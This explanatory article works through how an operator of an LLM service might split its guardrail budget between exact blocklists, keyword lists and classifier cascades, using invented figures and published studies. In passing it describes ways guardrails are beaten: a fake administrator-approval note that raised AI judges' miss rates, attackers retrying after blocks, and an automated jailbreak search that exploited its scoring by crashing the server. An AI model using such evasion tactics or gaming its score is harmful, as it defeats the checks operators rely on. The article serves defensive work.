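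A layer can also add nothing because it covers a different subject. Llama Guard 3 1B, a classifier from Meta, scored an F1 of zero on all three of Majhi and colleagues' test sets. Its 14 categories of harmful content don't include attempts to manipulate the model, so it labeled essentially all of the jailbreaks safe.

### A first stage without a list

Anthropic's probe, like Mitzenmacher's initial filter, keeps most of the traffic from reaching the next stage. Because the probe doesn't need a list, it avoids the initial filter's main fault in a guardrail, which is letting through nearly every novel attack.

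A Bloom filter with about six bits per key would match roughly 5.5% of unlisted prompts, the same share of traffic that Anthropic's probe escalates. Those matches are random, so only about 5.5% of novel attacks would reach the classifier. The probe escalates the exchanges that look most suspicious, so it should pass on a much larger share of novel attacks for the same amount of computation.

In return, the operator gives up the guarantee that every listed prompt reaches the next stage. A learned first stage can miss any attack, including a famous one, and the second stage can't correct the mistake. If the first stage escalates 95% of attacks and the second flags 90% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%. Even a perfect second stage would raise that only to 95%. This is why Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold in their two-stage cascade low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks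 in their internal test sets.

An operator with a cascade should therefore build the backup list by running the archive of known attacks through every stage. Scoring the archive with the second stage alone would leave out attacks that this stage can detect but never receives.

### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies holds a budget fixed and varies the share that goes to a blocklist. Majhi and colleagues come closest, because they ran LightGBM with and without the patterns. But they compared one set of patterns with none, and patterns are much broader than exact entries. Cunningham and colleagues compared learned filters with one another, as did Kramár and colleagues, and none of Luo and Han's combinations includes a blocklist.

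The test sets also can't measure the value of an exact blocklist. Majhi and colleagues removed duplicate prompts and checked that the familiar test set shared no text with the training data. Kramár and colleagues kept every test prompt out of training. This is good practice for testing a classifier, but a blocklist made from the training prompts would catch nothing in either test, however often real users repeat known attacks. A fair comparison would need real traffic in the order it arrived, including repeats, and a blocklist limited at each point to the attacks staff had already found.

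## How should the budget be split?

There is no published experiment to copy, so an operator has to work out the split from its own traffic. In the example below, the best result comes from combining a small blocklist of long, exact entries with a classifier that uses nearly all of the allowance for wrongful blocks. An entry belongs on the list only if it catches more harmful requests per wrongful block than lowering the classifier's threshold would.

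### The marginal rule

The operator wants to catch as many harmful requests as possible without exceeding limits on wrongful blocks and computation. Starting with the limit on wrongful blocks alone is easiest.

Suppose lowering the classifier's threshold slightly would catch one more harmful request for every ten extra wrongful blocks, while one blocklist entry catches one harmful request for every 50 wrongful blocks. The operator could delete the entry and lower the threshold until wrongful blocks returned to their old level, and the guardrail would then catch more harmful requests. The operator can repeat such swaps until none would increase the number caught.

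In symbols, let *H*(*w*) be the number of harmful requests the classifier catches when its threshold produces *w* wrongful blocks. Entry *i* adds *h*ᵢ catches and *b*ᵢ wrongful blocks, and the limit is *W*. The problem is to choose *w* and a set of entries that

maximise *H*(*w*) + Σ*h*ᵢ, subject to *w* + Σ*b*ᵢ ≤ *W*.

The standard method assigns a penalty λ to each wrongful block and maximises *H*(*w*) + Σ*h*ᵢ − λ(*w* + Σ*b*ᵢ). Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives *H*′(*w*) = λ, so λ is the number of extra catches the classifier would gain from one more wrongful block. Adding a blocklist entry raises the total if *h*ᵢ/*b*ᵢ is greater than λ.

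If computation is also limited, a change is worth making when its extra catches exceed λ times its extra wrongful blocks plus μ times its extra computation, where μ is the weight given to computation. Mitzenmacher's fixed size for the backup filter comes from the same kind of balancing, with memory as the limited resource.

The rule assumes that the classifier gains less and less from each further wrongful block, and that each entry uses only a small part of the allowance. A large group of entries can change the threshold a lot, so the operator has to compare the totals before and after.

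### Block what is likeliest to be harmful

The marginal rule is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result in statistics about the best test for a given false positive rate. Let *p*₁(*x*) be the share of harmful requests that have the text *x*, and *p*₀(*x*) the share of benign requests that have it. Under the lemma, the best rule blocks texts in descending order of likelihood ratio, *p*₁(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*), until it reaches the allowed number of wrongful blocks. Any other rule with the same number of wrongful blocks would have to replace some texts above the cut-off with texts below it, and would therefore catch fewer harmful requests.

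The number of catches per wrongful block equals the likelihood ratio times the ratio of harmful to benign requests in the traffic. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a likelihood ratio of 100 gives about 0.1 catches per wrongful block.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, applies the lemma to filters that check an AI agent's actions before they take effect. If the traffic doesn't react to the filter, no rule or combination of filters can beat the likelihood-ratio ranking based on the same information. Extra information can improve the result but doesn't always.

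A blocklist can help a good classifier because the classifier reduces each text to a single score, so a known jailbreak may share its score with thousands of harmless requests. An exact blocklist entry blocks only the jailbreak. A short keyword matches many more texts, both harmful and harmless, and as a group these may have a lower likelihood ratio than the requests just below the classifier's threshold.

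### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 10,000 are harmful, and the operator allows 5,000 wrongful blocks. The classifier's recall is 85% at a false positive rate of 0.02%, 90% at 0.04% and 91% at 0.05%. Staff have also prepared a set of long exact entries and a set of short keywords for the blocklist. They have counted the requests that each set matches, leaving out those the classifier already blocks.

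| Use of the allowance | Extra catches | Extra wrongful blocks | Catches per wrongful block | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long exact entries | 150 | 10 | 15 | 15,000 |
| Classifier, up to 0.02% | 8,500 | 2,000 | 4.25 | 4,250 |
| Classifier, from 0.02% to 0.04% | 500 | 2,000 | 0.25 | 250 |
| Classifier, from 0.04% to 0.05% | 100 | 1,000 | 0.10 | 100 |
| Short keywords | 60 | 3,000 | 0.02 | 20 |

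The long entries get budget first and the keywords last. The long entries leave 4,990 wrongful blocks for the classifier, almost the whole allowance. Adding the keywords cuts that to 1,990, so the operator has to raise the classifier's threshold, which lowers its recall to about 85%.

| Guardrail | Caught by classifier | Added by lists | Total caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 9,100 | 0 | 9,100 |
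| Classifier and long entries | 9,100 | 150 | about 9,250 |
| Classifier, long entries and keywords | 8,500 | 210 | about 8,710 |

The keywords catch 60 requests that nothing else would, but they lower the total number caught by 540. They would have to catch about 600 such requests to break even.

The last row slightly understates what the lists would add, because the stricter classifier misses 1,500 instead of 900, which leaves more for the lists to catch. If the lists' extra catches rose in the same proportion, from 210 to 350, the total would be 8,850, still 400 below the guardrail without keywords.

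Some of the keywords may still be worth keeping. Suppose five of them account for 40 of the 60 catches but only 100 of the 3,000 wrongful blocks. Those five produce 0.4 catches per wrongful block, four times the classifier's marginal rate, so adding only them raises total catches from about 9,250 to 9,280.

The minimum return that justifies a blocklist entry depends on the limit on wrongful blocks. With a limit of 3,000, the classifier's last step would return 0.25 catches per wrongful block, so an entry that returns 0.15 would no longer be worth keeping. An operator who tightens the limit should therefore review the blocklist as well as the classifier's threshold.

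In the best split, 9,250 of the 14,250 daily blocks (65%) are correct. That average obscures the much lower accuracy of the final step from 0.04% to 0.05%, which blocks ten more innocent requests for each additional harmful one it catches.

An operator without a fixed limit can choose how heavily to weigh wrongful flags against missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues gave wrongful flags on ordinary prompts ten times the weight of missed attacks, so another percentage point of wrongful flags is justified only if recall rises by at least ten points, a likelihood ratio of 10.

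The weights apply to rates, not numbers of requests, so this is less strict than it sounds. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a likelihood ratio of 10 means about 100 wrongful blocks for each additional harmful request caught, while the operator in the example accepts only ten. Anyone who borrows weights from another service has to convert them using their own base rate.

### Splitting computation

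A blocklist lookup uses so little computation that deleting the list frees almost none for the classifiers. The main choice is whether to use the budget to improve the first classifier or to send more traffic to the second.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the second stage of a cascade costs 100 units per request and the first costs one. The first stage escalates 5% of traffic, including 90% of attacks, and the second flags 90% of the attacks it receives. The average cost is six units and recall is 81%. The operator can afford three more units:

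| Change | Average cost | Attacks escalated | Overall recall | Catches gained per extra unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate 8% of traffic instead of 5% | 9 | 92% | 82.8% | 60 |
| Use a better first stage that costs 4 units | 9 | 95% | 85.5% | 150 |

Improving the first stage helps more here because the old one scores some attacks so low that a modest rise in escalation would still miss them. If the first stage already escalated 99% of attacks, neither change would help much, and the operator should improve the second stage instead. In one test by Cunningham and colleagues, a cascade with a probe as its first stage stopped more attacks than its second-stage classifier did alone, using a hundredth of the computation.

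Extra escalation can also be wasted. *CT0* (2026), which describes a language model for cybersecurity, tests a cascade on 2,000 harmful and 210 harmless requests written to resemble attacks:

| Filter | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| First stage, threshold 0.3 | 88.9% | 6.7% |
| First stage, threshold 0.2 | 95.5% | 16.2% |
| Cascade, escalating scores from 0.3 to 0.7 | 94.4% | 14.8% |

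A straight line between the two first-stage results gives a recall of about 94.5% at a false positive rate of 14.8%. The cascade ran its second stage on about 34% of requests but did no better than adjusting the first-stage threshold. The second stage was capable of more, since it caught 96.7% of attacks at the same false positive rate when run by itself on a smaller test set.

Most of the cascade's false positives seem to result from its choice of escalation band. It blocked requests that scored between 0.2 and 0.3 without a second check, and those requests account for 9.5 of its 14.8 percentage points of false positives. Escalating those requests would have given the second stage a chance to clear them.

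Escalating more prompts to the second stage can increase errors. For each language model that Kramár and colleagues paired with a probe, they found a best escalation rate, above which error rose. Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave lower error as the second stage than the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro at every level of cost.

### When delay, money or staff time is scarce

The best escalation rate depends on how the operator defines its delay limit. Suppose the first stage takes 5 milliseconds and the second takes 500. At an escalation rate of 4%, the average delay is 25 milliseconds, and at 6% it is 35. But the 95th percentile, the delay that 95% of requests stay within, jumps from 5 milliseconds to 505. An operator with a limit on the 95th percentile should keep escalation below 5%, while one with a limit on the average has more freedom to exceed that rate.

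An average cost per catch can hide a poor use of money. Suppose running a second learned filter on all traffic costs $1,500 a day and adds 100 catches, or $15 per catch. If the most suspicious 5% of traffic contains 80 of those catches, screening only that part costs $75 a day, or less than a dollar per catch. Screening the rest costs $1,425 a day for the other 20, or about $71 per catch.

Staff time should go to the work that adds the most catches per hour. Suppose that checking the 1,500 most promising list entries takes 25 hours and adds 150 catches a day, while checking the next 1,500 would take as long and add only 20. Labelling 3,000 training examples takes 50 hours and raises the classifier's recall by one percentage point, or 100 catches a day. Each hour of work then adds six daily catches on the first batch of entries, two on labelling and 0.8 on the second batch, so staff should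 check the first batch and then switch to labelling.

Some guardrails send flagged requests to a person instead of refusing them. *ScopeJudge* (2026), which tests monitors for AI agents that carry out authorised hacking, warns that too many false alarms can cause approval fatigue, where reviewers stop checking properly. It therefore recommends two settings, one that keeps recall high at low cost and one that raises recall as far as possible before false alarms become too common.

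When people review the flags, correct flags take staff time too. The order for flagging requests stays the same, because a higher likelihood ratio also means a larger share of the flags are correct. But the cut-off now depends on how many flags the team can read in total.

Operators may also weigh these resources differently. Luo and Han, for example, choose different combinations for operators who care most about security, answer quality or memory.

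### The procedure

1. Fix the limits on wrongful blocks, computation, delay and staff hours before looking at any results. Otherwise it is tempting to choose limits that suit a favourite filter.

2. Collect recent traffic and a separate set of attacks from families that the classifier's training data did not contain. The traffic shows how many innocent users the guardrail would block and how often known attacks repeat. The held-out families show how well it handles novel attacks. Operators can run a new guardrail in shadow mode, where it records its decisions without blocking anyone, as Cunningham and colleagues did for a month.

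3. Run every layer on every test request, including requests that an earlier layer would have stopped. Credit each layer only with the harmful requests that the others miss. If an entry matches 1,000 harmful requests a day and the classifier flags 980 of them, the entry adds 20.

4. Set the classifier's threshold so that it uses the whole allowance by itself. Then measure how many catches the last small step added per wrongful block. That number is the price for list entries.

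5. Test each entry by reading a sample of the requests that it alone would block. At a price of 0.1, an entry is worth keeping if at least one in 11 of those requests is harmful. In the worked example, a sample of 100 would contain about 94 harmful requests for the long entries and two for the keywords. Add the entries that pass, raise the threshold to bring wrongful blocks back to the limit, and check the price again.

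6. Repeat the measurements after every change to the classifier, because the value of each entry depends on what the classifier misses.

The operator also has to decide how much weight to give the held-out attacks. Recent traffic mostly shows attacks that someone has already detected, so tuning on it alone favours the blocklist, while a test made entirely of novel attacks favours the classifier. Kramár and colleagues reduced the related risk of fitting thresholds to the quirks of a test set by choosing the thresholds on prompts unrelated to coding and testing them on coding prompts.

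### Signs of a bad split

| What the operator sees | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| A group of entries causes 60% of wrongful blocks but adds less than 1% of catches | Entries are too short or too general | Requests that each entry alone blocks |
| Wrongful blocks stay far below the limit | The threshold is too high | Catches gained by lowering it |
| List matches rise but total catches don't | The classifier already flags most matches | Harmful requests that only the list catches |
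| Staff keep adding rewordings of the same attack | The list is doing the classifier's job | Recall after retraining on that attack |
| A wider escalation band helps only with unfamiliar attacks | The first stage gives new attacks low scores | A sample of requests that it confidently passed |

The first row describes the short keywords in the worked example. The last describes GuardChain, the pipeline built by Majhi and colleagues.

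### Automated tuning

Software can search through guardrail settings much faster than people can, but the result depends on what the search measures. In *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, Abdulkadir (2025) tested this with Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small language model. Four optional safety instructions and three filter settings gave 48 combinations. Abdulkadir tested all of them on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreaks and 50 harmless prompts.

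Abdulkadir then used Optuna, a program that chooses new settings to try based on earlier results. It ran 24 trials with ten prompts from each set, and Abdulkadir retested the best five on all 150 prompts. The search found settings about as good as the full test's best, in roughly an eighth of the time. Abdulkadir reports that it needed about a tenth as many evaluations, but that figure leaves out the retests. Including them, the search used 1,470 prompt evaluations instead of 7,200, or about a fifth.

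A more serious problem is that the score used in the Optuna search does not directly penalise refusing harmless requests, so a guardrail that refused everything could get an excellent score. The score combines attack success, harmful answers to harmless prompts, and delay, with weights that Abdulkadir picked by hand.

The same classifier also filtered the answers and judged the results. With the filter set to replace every answer that scored at least 0.5, 90% of jailbreaks still counted as successful. The classifier reads the prompt along with the answer, so it was probably marking many of the refusals the filter had substituted as harmful. The "strict" setting was more permissive, because it replaced only answers that scored at least 0.8.

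*MAS-Guard* (2026) describes a safer way to tune guardrails that follow a written prompt. An AI agent rewrites the prompt, examines the errors and tries again, but it can't change the scoring code. The tuning data is separate from the final test data, and the false positive rate must not exceed 1%.

That 1% cap on wrongful blocks is essential because the agent's main target is balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless requests allowed. A percentage point of either counts equally, so if one request in 1,000 is harmful, a guardrail could wrongly block almost 1,000 harmless requests to catch one more harmful one without lowering its score. Even the 1% cap would allow about 100,000 wrongful blocks in 10 million requests, so a large public service would need a much lower one.

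In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) reverse the problem by limiting the share of attacks missed and looking for the prompt that allows the most harmless requests. A prompt qualifies only if there is high statistical confidence that its miss rate is below the limit.

Testing more prompts requires more data, because each additional prompt raises the chance that a bad one passes by luck. Suppose a prompt may miss at most 10% of attacks, and the operator accepts a 10% chance of certifying a prompt that exceeds this limit. If the operator tests only one prompt and it misses nothing, it needs 22 test attacks to qualify. If the operator tests 20 prompts and applies the standard correction for multiple tests, each prompt that misses nothing needs 51.

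Jawad and colleagues compared two methods on 12 prompt-injection tests. The first, which tests 20 prompts written in advance, found no qualifying prompt in four tests. The second, which uses test results to guide later rewrites, found one in all 12. To keep the rewrites from overfitting to the test data, the second method reveals only limited information about each result and ends the search when further checks would undermine the guarantee.

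Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on new data from the same source. But on BIPIA, a test of instructions hidden in documents, the second method's prompts for GPT-5.4-mini blocked 22% of harmless inputs when the limit on misses was 10%, and 11% when it was 30%. Those rates would be far too high for most services, although BIPIA is harder than ordinary traffic.

A search can also pick a design that does well only because of chance or a badly written score. Kramár and colleagues tried about 2,500 probe designs using AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and keeps the best. The search closed about half the gap in test error between the starting design and the best possible result. But some of the apparent early progress came from lucky random starts, and the gains on new data were smaller than those seen during the search.

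In a separate search for jailbreaks, AlphaEvolve sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the server, because the score counted a missing answer as a success. Operators who tune a guardrail automatically should expect similar surprises and have people read examples of its errors before using the new settings.

### Rare harms give noisy estimates

An operator may have too few test attacks to measure precisely how many extra catches a threshold change gives per wrongful block. Suppose a test with 1,000 attacks shows 10 more catches after the last change in threshold. The 95% confidence interval for the true average is about 5 to 18 catches, or 0.05 to 0.18 catches per wrongful block in the worked example.

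That range is wide, but it doesn't change the decision about either group of entries, because the long entries return 15 and the keywords return 0.02. The operator needs a more precise estimate only for entries close to the price, and misjudging one of those does little harm because it adds about as much as it takes away.

The problem is worse when a harm is very rare. Ray tested 23 AI judges on 132 instructions, of which only 35 were harmful, and used half of the data to set each judge's threshold. When Ray required a guaranteed average miss rate of 5% or less, every judge had to block everything, because the method can't guarantee a miss rate below 1/(*n* + 1) with *n* harmful examples, which is 5.3% for 18 examples.

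The rate of wrongful blocks is much easier to estimate than recall, because harmless requests are plentiful. An operator can therefore enforce a firm limit on wrongful blocks even with only a rough estimate of recall.

Counting every catch equally may also be wrong for rare but severe harms. An operator can weight each catch by severity, or give the most dangerous subjects a separate share of the budget. The keywords in the worked example would break even when each of their catches mattered about ten times as much as an average one.

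### Attackers adapt to the split

The calculation assumes that blocking one request doesn't affect the next, but a blocked attacker can try again. Someone who fails 19 times and succeeds on the 20th attempt adds 19 catches to the operator's count and still gets the harmful answer. Operators should also count how many attackers eventually succeed, which usually requires paid testers.

Ray proves that error rates measured without blocking don't determine how well a guardrail will work once it starts to block. Two systems with identical error rates can have different outcomes if one stops after a block and the other tries something new.

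Ray also ran an AI agent on 389 tasks with and without a filter on its actions. A strict filter prevented 34 attacks that succeeded without it, but five others succeeded only when the filter was on. A more permissive filter prevented 29 attacks, but 22 others succeeded only when it was on. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs, but an operator who counted only the prevented attacks would greatly overestimate the permissive filter's benefit.

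In a larger test with 949 runs, the strict filter reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78% of the agent's actions and lowered the share of completed tasks from 25% to 18%.

Attackers can also learn to lower a classifier's scores. In another of Ray's tests, adding a short note claiming that an administrator had approved the request raised the miss rates of eight of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. When attackers adopt a method like this, the operator has to measure again how much misuse the classifier catches for its share of the budget.

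Exact entries catch less as attackers reword their prompts, but they block so few innocent users that they can remain worthwhile for a long time. If the long entries' daily catches fell from 150 to 20, they would still make two catches per wrongful block, 20 times the rate needed to justify keeping them. Broad keywords keep blocking innocent users even after attackers stop using the words.

### Entries the operator has to keep

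Some blocklist entries are required by law, contract or company policy. The operator should subtract the wrongful blocks these entries cause from the allowance, then divide the rest by the marginal rule. If the keywords in the worked example were compulsory, including them would mean 540 fewer catches a day, a figure worth showing to whoever requires them.

China's recommended national standard *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) calls for providers of public generative AI services to check users' input with keywords, classification models and other methods. A reference appendix suggests a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated at least once a week.

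The appendix sets a minimum number of keywords for each of 17 kinds of risk, and these minimums add up to 2,500. Providers can choose the other 7,500 or more themselves, and can favour longer, more specific phrases. The standard also discourages excessive blocking. It tells providers to refuse clearly extreme or harmful questions and answer all others, and the appendix recommends testing with at least 500 questions the model should refuse and 500 it should answer.

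The section on user input calls for detection but doesn't explicitly require a refusal for every keyword match. A provider might be able to send matches to a stronger classifier instead, although it would need legal advice first. Suppose the keywords in the worked example were used this way, and the stronger classifier confirmed 90% of the harmful matches and cleared 90% of the harmless ones. The keywords would then add 54 catches and 300 wrongful blocks, or 0.18 catches per wrongful block. That is above the minimum of 0.1, so the keywords would be worth keeping, though they would require about 3,000 extra checks a day.
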